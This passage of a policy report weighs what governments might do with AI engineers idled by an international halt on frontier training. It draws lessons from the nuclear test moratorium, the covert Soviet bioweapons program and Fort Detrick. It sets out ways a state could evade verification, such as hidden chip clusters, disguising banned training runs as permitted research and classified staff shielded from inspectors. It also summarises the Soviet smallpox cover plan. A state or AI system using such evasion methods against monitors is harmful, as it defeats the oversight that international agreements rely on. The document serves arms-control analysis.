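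It is harder to tell whether employing weapons scientists helped end the moratorium. Burr and Montford, in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), attribute its end to pressure for tests on both sides of the Cold War. Teller wanted to test, but Bradbury had thought a pause might help his laboratory. Moore, in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, found no strong lobbying for tests from Britain's atomic scientists. In July 1961 Andrei Sakharov, a leading Soviet weapons designer, told Premier Khrushchev that resuming tests would be a mistake. Khrushchev told him to leave politics to the politicians. The scientists' views may therefore matter less than a government's ability to call on their skills.

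### Readiness after the 1963 treaty

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban all nuclear tests except those underground. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who led the US military, demanded four safeguards in return, including that the country stay ready to resume the banned tests. The Air Force kept special aircraft for this purpose, and laboratory staff took part in realistic exercises.

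That program lasted about 12 years, until the Air Force withdrew its support in 1975. According to Ogle's editors, it lost its funding as a return to atmospheric tests began to seem unlikely. President Ford removed the word "promptly" from the safeguard. An official promise of readiness evidently doesn't preserve skills for long without money and work for people to do.

### Stockpile stewardship since 1992

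The United States carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992, shortly before Congress temporarily halted testing. President Clinton extended the halt, and in August 1995 he called for a treaty banning nuclear explosions of any size. This ruled out the repeat of the 1960 experiments that some officials had wanted.

Clinton made his support for the treaty conditional on six safeguards, three of which concerned the laboratories. The government would run a Stockpile Stewardship Program to keep existing warheads safe and reliable without tests, maintain modern laboratories whose programs could attract and keep good scientists, and preserve the basic ability to resume testing. The other safeguards covered monitoring, intelligence, and the President's right to leave the treaty if he could no longer be confident in an important type of warhead.

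The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, considers ratification unlikely until two-thirds of the Senate supports it. The halt on tests is still voluntary, but the Stockpile Stewardship Program has continued.

Scientists in the program take apart sample warheads to look for signs of aging and simulate explosions on supercomputers. Since 1997 they have also carried out more than 30 subcritical experiments, in which explosives squeeze plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. At Livermore's National Ignition Facility, they fire lasers at tiny fuel capsules to study fusion. Every year the laboratory directors report whether they need a nuclear test, and they have never asked for one.

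The program cost about $4.5 billion a year in the late 1990s, when the three weapons laboratories had more than 20,000 employees, many of whom did other work. Today's spending is harder to compare because the budget also pays for factories and new warheads. The government spent about $19 billion on nuclear weapons activities in fiscal 2024, including roughly $3 billion for research and engineering. At $400,000 each, including overhead, 4,000 idled AI engineers would cost $1.6 billion a year. The country could afford to employ them if it thought their skills were as important as those of weapons scientists.

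Readiness to conduct a nuclear test has declined. According to the government's 2018 stockpile plan, a simple test would take 6 to 10 months to prepare, and a fully instrumented one would take two to three years.

### Did the laboratories keep their skills?

Many of the people who worked on live tests have retired. A designer who was 30 at the last test would be 64 in 2026. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed weapons designers and argued that much of their skill was judgment, which the designers had learned by comparing their predictions with test results and could not fully write down for their successors.

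The best-known loss of knowledge involved manufacturing. In the 2000s the government wanted to refurbish the W76, a submarine missile warhead, and needed a classified material called Fogbank. It had kept few records of how to make Fogbank, and almost everyone who knew had retired or left. Workers managed to make it again after long delays and at least $69 million in extra spending. They discovered that the original process had depended on an impurity that nobody had known was important.

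Other evidence is more encouraging. In 2009 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, concluded that the laboratories could keep the existing warheads working for decades, but worried that unstable programs and a sense that the work no longer mattered were putting the staff's expertise at risk. In 2012 a National Academies panel judged that the country was better able to maintain its weapons without tests than it had been a decade earlier. In 2022 the National Ignition Facility produced more fusion energy than its lasers delivered to the target, which the laboratories could hardly have done if they had lost their best people.

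The laboratories probably understand the physics better than they did in 1992, but fewer of their staff have ever compared a design with a real explosion. This could make them overconfident. Robert Thorn, a deputy director of Los Alamos, told Congress in 1985 about a new warhead that most experts considered ready. A few insisted on one more test under different conditions, and the warhead failed dramatically. Ogle's editors quote his testimony as a reason to keep testing. Thorn and one of those editors also wrote the Los Alamos report on hydronuclear experiments, so the gloomiest accounts of the moratorium come from a small group who opposed a long test ban. But Thorn's example is specific, and nobody can rule out a similar mistake today without testing.

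### Trump's order to resume testing

In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered the Department of War to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His meaning was unclear, partly because the Energy Department is responsible for nuclear tests. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) noted that some expected nuclear explosions, while others thought he meant missile tests. Energy Secretary Chris Wright soon said that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. A year later, the administration still hadn't made clear whether it would carry out explosive tests, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*.

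The specialists Losey interviewed for *Experts* (2025) warned that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and could catch up. The United States has carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests and China about 45, so a halt preserves an American advantage.

The test halt has not stopped the government from planning new weapons. Two senators have asked the Pentagon to explain its plans for new lower-yield weapons, according to Defense Daily's *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration’s tactical nuclear plans*. Designers can base new warheads on ones their predecessors tested, and use the knowledge and tools that stewardship has preserved.

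### How well the comparison fits AI

Nuclear tests are easier to detect than AI training, but small ones can also be hard to detect. Sensors in other countries can pick up the seismic waves from an underground explosion. In December 1958 the Atomic Energy Commission heard that the proposed sensor network might miss underground tests as large as 5 to 20 kilotons, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Sensors have improved greatly since then, but a country can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity.

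The weapons laboratories that stay ready to test also still work on detecting other countries' tests. On September 30, 2026, NNSA set off conventional explosives under the Nevada desert to improve its detection of low-yield nuclear explosions (NNSA, 2026). According to Newsbomb's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek news report, scientists were particularly interested in the weaker seismic signal from an explosion in a cavity. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment to allegations that China has been secretly testing this way.

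A training run produces no signal comparable to the seismic waves from a nuclear test. Inspectors could look at a data center's electricity use, heat or chip purchases, but they would then have to show that the data center was training a new model rather than running an existing one.

Small experiments are also more useful in AI than in weapons design. Thorn and Westervelt think hydronuclear experiments contribute essentially nothing to the design of new boosted weapons, which use a little fusion fuel to strengthen the explosion. The fusion starts only after a substantial nuclear explosion has begun, so a designer can't study it in an experiment that releases nuclear energy equivalent to a thousandth of a pound of high explosive. AI researchers routinely test training methods on small models before using them on large ones, so a laboratory that did only permitted small-scale research could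 make real progress toward the next frontier model.

A government also has a good reason to employ weapons scientists because the plutonium, explosives and electronics in its warheads age. An AI model's weights don't age, so a government would find it harder to justify employing hundreds of pretraining researchers for decades, though it could justify keeping engineers to run and secure its existing models. One possible justification for keeping the researchers is that they could work on verification.

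An AI agreement could also avoid repeating the Eisenhower government's approach to the hydronuclear experiments. It could require a laboratory to describe any borderline training run beforehand to a joint technical body, which would decide whether the run was legal. The laboratory would have to reveal some of its plans, which military employers would dislike. But if it decided such questions itself, in secret, other governments would have to trust it a great deal.

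## The Soviet bioweapons program after the 1972 ban

The Biological Weapons Convention left each government to judge whether its own laboratories complied. The Soviet Union signed it in April 1972 and then greatly expanded the work it banned, much of it in institutes presented as civilian. Tens of thousands of people worked in the program. Western governments were suspicious for years but could prove little until a senior scientist from the program defected in 1989.

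### A treaty without inspectors

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in November 1969, and Britain proposed a treaty to ban such weapons worldwide. The British draft would have outlawed research and allowed on-site inspections. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, reports that the Americans and Soviets dropped both provisions from the text they negotiated. The treaty bans developing, making and stockpiling biological weapons but permits research for peaceful purposes, such as vaccines. According to GAO's *Biological Weapons* (2000), such research is hard to distinguish from weapons work because both use the same equipment and methods.

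The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since about 1928, but by the late 1960s the program was making little progress. Part of the reason was Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whose false theories Stalin and Khrushchev backed. The state suppressed ordinary genetics until 1964 (Zilinskas 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who later worked in the program, claimed that the military had considered shutting it down.

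The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov helped to save the Soviet bioweapons program. He advised the Politburo, the top leadership of the Communist Party, and wanted the Soviet Union to catch up in genetic engineering. Zilinskas thinks he saw military money as the quickest way to do that. Ovchinnikov is supposed to have said that nobody in the party would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The quotation may be apocryphal, but most of the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed considered him the most influential person behind the new program. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the old program, was his ally. At the end of 1971, a few months before the ban was signed, the party's Central Committee approved a huge expansion.

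Some Soviet officials may have believed that the Americans were cheating too. The FBI and the US Army had encouraged this belief by using a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence that a secret American program continued after 1969. The White House learned of the operation in early 1971, and it ended by the middle of that year. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the operation hadn't affected the Soviet decision. It was still a very bad idea. A government that joins an AI halt should check that its own spies aren't doing something similar.

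### Biopreparat

A secret 1971 order called for a new organization, Biopreparat, which opened in 1973 or 1974, depending on the source. Officially it was a civilian enterprise that made medicines and vaccines, and it did make them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* says that about half the staff worked on new weapons and half on cures. But its directors were military officers officially in the reserves, and its main customer was the Defense Ministry, according to the Arms Control Association's *Building a Forward Line of Defense*.

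Biopreparat was one part of a program with 40 to 50 sites, which also included the military's own institutes, as well as laboratories under the ministries of health and agriculture. At least seven or eight factories were ready to switch to making weapons before a major war. Together they could have started producing thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of being ordered to.

Biopreparat inherited some of its staff from a military bureau that designed bioweapons factories, and attracted others with money and equipment that were scarce elsewhere in Soviet science. Vladimir Pasechnik, a Leningrad scientist who hoped to develop medicines, got his own institute, with a generous budget for Western instruments and good staff. An idled pretraining researcher might find a similar offer hard to refuse, especially if the institute's stated purpose was to cure diseases.

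Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head from 1988 to 1992, described how the cover worked for smallpox. Only two laboratories in the world were supposed to have the virus, one in Atlanta and one in Moscow. In testimony to Congress, Alibek (1998), in *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*, listed the main steps of a plan he had overseen:

1. Get the Moscow collection moved to Vector, a Siberian institute that was already studying smallpox as a weapon.
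2. Map the virus's genes, which was easy to justify because the World Health Organization planned to destroy the last samples.
3. Use the map to find related viruses, such as mousepox, that could replace smallpox in most experiments.
4. Alter the genes of those viruses, and say that the aim was to develop vaccines.

A visitor could have seen almost any of these experiments without learning what they were for. Alibek doubted, though, that foreign scientists would believe the vaccine story, because better ways of making vaccines existed. An AI laboratory could disguise its work in the same way by testing a forbidden training method on a model of protein structures, which it would be allowed to build.

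### How many people it employed

Estimates differ partly because some cover Biopreparat and others the whole program.

| Source | Group counted | People |
|---|---|---|
| Alibek | Biopreparat | about 32,000 |
| Alibek | Whole program, around 1990 | over 60,000 |
| Federation of American Scientists | Biopreparat, lower estimate | 25,000–32,000 |
| Federation of American Scientists | Biopreparat, higher estimate | over 40,000 |
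| Arms Control Association | Biopreparat | roughly 40,000 |
| Arms Control Association | Agricultural laboratories | about 10,000 |

GAO also gives a total of 60,000 but got it from Alibek, so both figures are one man's estimate. He was well placed to know Biopreparat's size but less well placed to know the military's.

Most of these people were not weapons experts. They included factory workers, office staff and scientists who made ordinary medicines. The International Science and Technology Center paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. Around 2000, one of its officials estimated that as many as 5,000 senior biological weapons scientists remained, along with 10,000 others with useful skills.

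### What the staff knew

The program restricted information by level of access, so many employees could do their jobs without knowing they were part of a weapons program. Even Pasechnik, who ran an institute, told interviewers that for a long time he didn't know his work violated the treaty, according to The Guardian (2001). He had an obvious reason to say so after he defected, but the secrecy makes his claim fairly believable.

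Scientists in the secret laboratories had to attend briefings where KGB officers told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some of the scientists found this a crude appeal to patriotism, but they couldn't easily check the claim, and it gave them a reason to keep working.

Biopreparat's managers knew much more about the science but had no access to decisions about how the military would use the weapons. They learned what they could from talking to officers, and many guessed that the target was China. Full access required a special "F clearance," which very few officials or officers had when the program began. The program was kept more secret than the nuclear one because it was about to become illegal. Zilinskas points to a two-volume study, based on interviews with former Soviet strategists between 1990 and 1993,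 that never mentions biological weapons.

Such divisions would be harder to maintain in frontier AI training if Luan is right that every part of the work affects the others. A pretraining researcher would probably notice that she was training a large general-purpose model, but she might not know whether the agreement allowed it. Her employer could tell her that it had an exemption or that China was already cheating.

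### How it came to light

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, a large city in the Urals. The wind carried them over part of the city and six villages beyond it, and at least 68 people died. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western experts disagreed about whether to believe this, since people can catch anthrax from infected livestock. The military closed the plant and moved production to Kazakhstan.

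American officials suspected an accident at a weapons plant, but they couldn't inspect the site or examine the victims. Two local pathologists had hidden tissue samples from the KGB, and these later showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. In 1994, 15 years after the accident, a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson reported that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

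Pasechnik defected to Britain in October 1989 and described a far larger program than Western intelligence had imagined. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and diplomats pressed the Soviet government as many as 15 times to close it. Politburo documents show that Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the program, but he repeatedly denied it to President Bush and Prime Minister Thatcher. Leitenberg adds that Soviet officers habitually lied to Gorbachev as well, so he may not have known everything.

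In 1991 American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites. They found large production tanks that had been carefully cleaned and laboratories stripped of equipment, and their hosts evaded questions. The program was still running, and Alibek told Congress that Soviet officials "covered up the evidence as best they could." The inspectors knew where to go and what to ask largely because of Pasechnik, but they still didn't get an admission.

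Alibek was on a Soviet team that toured American sites that December. He found no weapons program, which meant the KGB briefings had been false. He recalls in *Biohazard* that he left Biopreparat early in 1992, after 17 years there. He moved to the United States and confirmed much of Pasechnik's account. Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, admitted under American pressure that the Soviet Union had run an offensive program and that it had continued until March 1992, 17 years after the treaty took effect.

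Yeltsin promised to end the program but left the officers who had run it in place. After more defections, Russia agreed in September 1992 to open its military biological sites to American and British visitors. It then dragged out talks over the details, which ended in 1996 without any visits. The three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014, and Leitenberg thinks nobody outside Russia knows whether or when their weapons work stopped.

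The insiders' evidence has a large gap for the same reason. Zilinskas notes that the scientists who defected or spoke out came only from the nominally civilian side, not from the military institutes. His book with Leitenberg, reviewed in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, relies heavily on interviews with former program scientists. In 1998 the general who had headed the military institutes' directorate still denied the Sverdlovsk leak. He admitted that the institute there had built copies of American germ bombs, but said the purpose was to learn how to measure an attack.

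### What happened to the staff at Fort Detrick

The United States had a much smaller program to close. Fort Detrick in Maryland, its main laboratory for biological weapons, employed 1,792 civilians in the program when Nixon announced his decision. GAO's *Problems Associated With Converting Defense Research Facilities To Meet Different Needs*, from 1972, follows what became of them:

| Date | Civilian staff remaining |
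|---|---|
| November 1969 | 1,792 |
| April 1971 | 975 |
| December 1971 | 570, of whom 147 worked in research |

The Army tried to hold the group together. Expert panels said the laboratories were too valuable to lose, and the federal health department was interested in taking them over. But the department had no firm plan or budget, and some of its officials didn't want to be associated with germ warfare. In late 1970 members of Congress dropped a proposal to give the department $15 million for the conversion because they wanted it to plan first. Meanwhile people retired or found other jobs, and the Army let 347 go in August 1971. Others moved to two other Army sites, and the Department of Agriculture took 20 people to study plant diseases.

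Nixon went to Fort Detrick that October to announce that part of it would become a cancer research center. In *Remarks Announcing the Conversion of Fort Detrick*, he described scientists there as now "devoting their efforts toward saving life," but most of the weapons scientists had already left. The center opened in June 1972 with 21 employees and had 850 by 1977, according to DeVine's *Frederick National Laboratory Celebrates 40 Years*.

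A smaller site, Pine Bluff in Arkansas, did better. The Food and Drug Administration planned to hire all the scientists and technicians there and most of the other staff, about 300 people. The agency already wanted a center for testing the safety of food and drugs, and it had money to start. An agency that wants to absorb AI teams should probably have the jobs and the budget ready before a halt begins. The cancer center opened 31 months after Nixon's announcement, and AI engineers are unlikely to wait that long.

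The cancer center took over 67 buildings and 68 acres, according to the National Cancer Institute's *About NCI Frederick*. Those acres were under 6 percent of the site's land. Next door, the Army kept its medical institute for infectious diseases, which does defensive work such as developing vaccines. The treaty permits this work, but the remaining 147 researchers were due to transfer to the Army's medical service, so some of them probably kept working with dangerous germs for the same employer.

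Nixon invited foreign scientists, including Soviet ones, to see for themselves. Four Soviet officials came in August 1972, when the conversion had barely started, and the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas believes Smirnov told colleagues that the Americans had just moved the work to companies and universities, which an empty laboratory couldn't disprove. If OpenAI shut down a training cluster, Chinese officials would similarly want to know where the pretraining researchers had gone.

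### Paying the Soviet scientists

Russia cut Biopreparat's funding after 1992. When GAO visited six former weapons institutes in 1999, their managers said they had lost up to half their staff, though they had tried to keep the senior scientists. American officials feared that the rest would sell their skills, and reported that Iran was trying to recruit them.

The United States set aside about $20 million between 1994 and 1999 for civilian research at former Soviet bioweapons institutes. The grants reached more than 2,200 people, including over 745 senior scientists. That averages about $9,000 each over six years, which was useful in Russia at the time but would be too little to attract many idled AI engineers.

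GAO warned that the grants could also maintain the scientists' weapons skills, and that nothing would stop them from later using those skills at a closed military site. But the money got American officials into more than 30 of about 50 nonmilitary institutes. Leitenberg says this access gave assurance that the former Biopreparat and agricultural sites were doing civilian work. He also thinks that virtually no weapons expertise spread to other countries. Alibek claimed the opposite in his memoir, but Leitenberg was writing about 15 years later, when more evidence of any spread should have emerged.

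The grants suggest a better arrangement for an AI halt than ordinary defense hiring. Several governments could jointly fund the researchers' new work in return for the right to visit them.

### What an AI halt would share with the Soviet case

The Soviet leadership decided to break the treaty and then recruited the scientists it needed, so hiring them didn't cause the decision. The case is therefore weak evidence that hiring AI engineers would tempt a government to cheat if it had intended to comply. It is good evidence that a government already set on cheating could hide thousands of specialists in respectable jobs.

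Ovchinnikov wanted money for his field and got it partly by warning that the Americans would turn the new biology into weapons. AI researchers who had lost their funding in a halt could make a similar argument about AI to generals, and some would sincerely believe it.

An AI agreement could avoid the convention's worst weakness, its lack of inspections. The draft by Scher and colleagues provides for monitoring of both chips and research. But Britain's draft of the convention also provided for inspections, until the superpowers removed them. The visits of 1991 also suggest that if inspectors give their hosts time to prepare, they may see only tanks that have already been cleaned.

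AI development differs from bioweapons work most in the equipment it needs. A few scientists can do important work on germs in an ordinary laboratory, while a frontier training run needs a large data center. This should make a covert training run much easier to find than a covert germ laboratory, though small-scale research on training methods would still be easy to hide. But the Soviet factories were also large, and outsiders mainly had difficulty showing what happened inside them. They would have the same difficulty with a data center.

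AI engineers in a democracy would find it easier to expose cheating than Soviet scientists did. They can travel and talk to reporters, although revealing classified work is a crime. Some proposals for a halt would also protect whistleblowers. A covert program in China would be closer to the Soviet case.

A covert AI program could also be far smaller, so fewer people could expose it. If Biopreparat and its partners had about 5,000 senior scientists, and the first defected after 15 years, from 1974 to 1989, the rate was one defection per 75,000 person-years. At that rate, a team of 300 AI engineers would take an average of 250 years to produce its first defector. The real rate would surely be higher in a country that lets its citizens leave. But even if each engineer were a hundred times as likely to come forward, the average wait would be two and a half years, while a frontier training run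 can take as little as a few months.

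## Covert and exempted AI programs under a halt

A defector might come forward too late, so an agreement to halt AI training would need other ways to catch a government that cheats. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes many. It would limit a state's training runs and let inspectors monitor its computers, but other governments would learn much less about what the state's employees do than about its computers. They would learn least about employees in classified jobs, where many idled engineers would work if defense and intelligence agencies hired them.

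The argument that absorption would feed covert or exempted programs rests on four claims:

1. Few people can lead a frontier training run, so a government that hires them gains a rare ability.
2. Defense and intelligence agencies have guarded sites and large computers.
3. Secrecy keeps outsiders from learning what those people and computers are for.
4. Rival governments will assume the worst and may start programs of their own.

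All four are at least partly true. But a government could often cheat without hiring anyone in advance, and some government jobs would add very little to the danger.

### What the draft treaty would let a government do

Article I of the draft by Scher and colleagues would prohibit governments themselves from developing superintelligence or doing anything that would "materially advance" toward it. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Military laboratories would be barred from training frontier models, just as companies such as OpenAI would be.

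A new international office, the Coalition Technical Body, could authorize runs above the limit of 10^24 operations for purposes such as safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medicine. Military use isn't on the list. The office's director could add other activities that seem safe, but the United States and China could each veto them. China could therefore block an American military exemption.

Most military uses of AI wouldn't need an exemption. Suppose Pentagon engineers retrain an existing model on a billion tokens of maintenance manuals, and the model uses 30 billion parameters at a time. That takes about 2 × 10^20 operations, roughly a fiftieth of the level at which monitoring starts.

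Computers at secret sites are a harder problem. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a declared and monitored facility, even if it belonged to an intelligence agency. At sensitive sites, Article VII would allow more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues expect that militaries may not want any monitoring, and see reduced access as a compromise. They concede that other countries may find unequal rules unfair.

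If inspectors couldn't tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. The United States would be very unlikely to switch off El Capitan, Livermore's nuclear weapons computer, if Chinese officials didn't trust a sensor. But if governments ignored this rule at their most secret sites, inspectors' lighter access to those sites would amount to an exemption.

Inspectors could also ask to visit a suspicious site, and the host would have 24 hours to let them in. But the draft's Executive Council would have to approve each visit unanimously, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own laboratories. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states no such right of refusal, according to Scher, although no state has ever demanded a short-notice inspection under it.

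### National-security exceptions in other agreements

Existing laws and treaties handle military exceptions very differently.

| Agreement or law | What it excepts | Who decides | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft AI treaty | Activities judged safe, with no military category | Technical body, subject to US and Chinese vetoes | Technical body oversees the work |
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | AI systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes | In practice, the government using them | None under the act |
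| Council of Europe's AI convention (2024) | National defense and the protection of national security | Each government | None required |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Up to a metric ton of the most dangerous chemicals, for research, medicine or protection | The treaty sets the limit | Declarations and inspections |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements | Nuclear material for submarine reactors | The government and the nuclear inspectorate agree on terms | Normal inspections stop during military use |

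The EU exception applies regardless of who does the work, so it covers contractors as well as soldiers. That makes some sense in a law that mostly regulates products. In a halt agreement, the same wording would let a defense ministry hire an entire pretraining team and continue its work.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model for exempting defense AI work from a halt than the submarine exception in nuclear safeguards, because it caps the exempted work and lets inspectors see it. The submarine exception is more worrying because a navy could keep nuclear material away from normal inspections for years. Brazil and Australia both want nuclear-powered submarines and have been discussing terms with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

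A halt may not need to cover weapons. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify rules for data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort, but that detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons face severe political obstacles.

Other halt proposals handle exemptions differently or ignore them. In 2023 Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body allowed to build advanced AI. It could hire some of the idled staff, but it would continue the work that most supporters of a halt fear. Scher and colleagues mention a jointly monitored project only as a possible condition for lifting restrictions. The public statement against superintelligence that tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025 doesn't discuss exemptions.

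### What hiring adds to scarce skills

David Luan's estimate that fewer than 150 people could lead a frontier training run supports the claim that such people are scarce. But a government that decided to cheat on a halt could recruit them even if they still worked at AI companies. An intelligence officer could, for example, contact a pretraining researcher who had stayed at OpenAI to keep old models running.

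Hiring researchers earlier would mostly save time and attract less attention. They would already have clearances, know their colleagues and have an ordinary reason to enter a secure building every day.

The time saved would matter most if the agreement ended. Scher and colleagues would require a state to give 12 months' notice before leaving and to give up its large AI clusters during that time. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months' notice, partly because a company has built a frontier data center in about that time. With only four months' notice, a government that still had to get security clearances for its staff could fall several months behind one that already had a cleared team.

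Finke also warns that if a halt has a fixed end date, developers may spend its last months preparing to restart. Agencies could do the same, and simply keeping pretraining researchers on staff would probably be legal.

### Project Overcast

Scher and colleagues cite Project Overcast to show that a state can control experts by "simply paying them well to act in the interest of the state."

In July 1945 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff approved a plan to bring up to 350 German specialists to the United States temporarily to help with the war against Japan and later weapons research. As relations with the Soviet Union worsened, keeping the specialists away from the Soviets became more important. Officials renamed the program Paperclip, and it eventually brought over about 1,600 people. President Truman's rules excluded active Nazis, but officers got around them by rewriting some recruits' files.

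The best-known group was the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun and about 120 colleagues. They worked in Texas until 1950 and then in Huntsville, Alabama, where they developed the Redstone, a nuclear-capable missile. The Soviet Union took more than 2,000 German specialists east in October 1946.

Overcast is a poor precedent for a halt because the government wanted the Germans to build weapons, and no treaty prohibited that. The Alsos Mission, which the same commentary mentions, is a closer precedent for denying their skills to a rival. It was an Allied operation to find German nuclear scientists, and Britain held ten of them in a country house for six months without putting them to work on a bomb. A democracy could hardly intern AI engineers, so it would have to pay them, and the work it paid them to do would matter a great deal.

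### Hidden computers

A covert team would need chips. The table uses speeds from Scher and colleagues to show how long hidden clusters of various sizes would take to reach the draft's limit and to complete a run 100 times larger.

| Hidden chips (H100 equivalents) | Run of 10^24 operations | Run of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | just over 1 day | 4 months |
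| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centers with about 10,000 chips, but *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that nobody can completely rule out a hidden facility with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though the larger one would be difficult to hide. It traces 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, and estimates that further tracing would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. The largest hidden cluster could therefore have at most about a million chips, and is probably smaller because the untraced chips are probably scattered among many owners.

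A cluster of 1,000 chips could therefore break the treaty in under two weeks, but would take years to complete a very large training run. Better training methods could shorten that time. According to Scher and colleagues, the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. A secret team would surely make slower progress than a whole industry. But even if it only halved the requirement each year, after five years the cluster could match in about five weeks what would take it three years today.

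Hiring idled engineers could make the most difference in a covert program, because a government that already has 1,000 hidden chips needs good researchers to get more out of them. However, Scher cites evidence that several of the most important algorithmic improvements have different effects at small and large scales, so researchers with a small cluster may choose the wrong ones. They might be tempted to test their ideas on a large monitored cluster, but inspectors there would review the training code for unfamiliar methods.

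Secure government sites would help a covert AI program less than suggested by the argument that it is dangerous for agencies to hire idled engineers. The sites' existing supercomputers are well known, so inspectors would watch them from the start. A covert program would need an undeclared cluster, which it could put in a military base or an ordinary warehouse.

### Checking on people

Under Article IX of the draft, each government would have an agency that stayed in touch with people working close to banned research, explained the rules and punished violations. American and Chinese officials could interview former researchers, monitor where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organizations. The researcher's own government could sit in on the interview to prevent misconduct. The version of Article IX on the *If Anyone Builds It* book website would also monitor researchers' "whereabouts,"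 which could reveal that someone was spending her days at a secret site.

The commentary on Article IX in Scher and colleagues' paper draws on nuclear inspections, where a 1997 protocol lets inspectors look for undeclared material and interview the people who run a facility. To protect secrets, Scher and colleagues suggest borrowing a common rule of intelligence sharing, under which nobody passes on information without permission from the agency that supplied it. They think that a determined intelligence service would notice a large covert effort, but that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could escape attention.

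Scher's follow-up paper of June 2026 lists 28 ways to verify a research ban or strengthen confidence in it. Eight are for covert projects, 12 are for declared organizations, five concern chips, and three aim to stop knowledge and software from spreading. Scher informally ranks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering as the most effective against covert projects. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart also favored whistleblower programs and interviews, because they have worked in other fields and can test many kinds of claims.

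A classified job would weaken most of these checks:

| Check | Engineer at an ordinary company | Engineer in a classified job |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | Can describe most of her work | May be able to discuss very little |
| Employment records | Usually give a fair idea of her duties | May show only her employer |
| Resident auditor | Can read code and experiment records | May be unable to enter |
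| Signed statements from several employees | Colleagues often know about each other's projects | Colleagues may know only their own part |
| Whistleblowing | Treaty would override her nondisclosure agreement | She may fear prosecution under secrecy laws |
| Foreign intelligence | Can use many public sources | Has fewer sources, but may notice the hiring |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that intelligence gathering doesn't depend on the suspected government's help, so it would be least affected if that government refused to cooperate. Whistleblower programs depend more on cooperation because regular interviews with employees make them more effective. Interviews can also draw information from employees who never intended to reveal anything.

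The draft treaty would ban criminal charges against whistleblowers, including officials and contractors. Congress would probably have to change the laws on classified information for this to help an engineer with a clearance. The treaty would also offer her and her family asylum abroad. Scher suggests adding a reward, like those the Securities and Exchange Commission pays to people who report fraud. Those rewards are 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and have totaled more than $2 billion since 2010. But a government might regard a reward for exposing its secret program as a bribe to betray the country.

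Scher suggests that declared organizations have high-risk researchers work in secure rooms without their phones. Intelligence agencies already have such rooms, but they control who enters. The rooms would help verification only if inspectors could go in and monitor the work.

### How much research would survive a ban

Scher guesses that a ban would cut effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, because he expects investors to leave and researchers to fear prison and disgrace. If he is right, the work of the roughly 4,000 frontier staff at American companies would fall to the equivalent of 40 to 400 people.

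A government program could avoid much of this pressure. Officials could fund it secretly, promise not to prosecute anyone and tell the staff they were protecting their country. A covert team of 300 could therefore account for most of the frontier research left in the United States. Scher's percentage may be reasonable for companies and universities, but it is a poor guide to what a determined state could do.

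Scher suggests that national leaders make clear that joining a covert project is a serious offense, even under orders. He cites a 1973 directive by James Schlesinger, then director of the CIA, that told employees to report any activity outside the agency's legal charter. Their reports filled about 700 pages and described illegal surveillance and plots to kill foreign leaders. This is good evidence that intelligence staff will report wrongdoing when their director asks, but a leader who wanted the covert program would have no reason to ask.

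### China's state employers

Chinese agencies could recruit company engineers in several ways, though little is public about how often they do. The People's Liberation Army hires civilians through open recruitment. Its National University of Defense Technology built Tianhe-2, which was the world's fastest supercomputer from 2013 to 2016. The government's policy of "military-civil fusion" encourages the armed forces to use technology and staff from companies and universities, so an engineer might do military work without leaving her employer.

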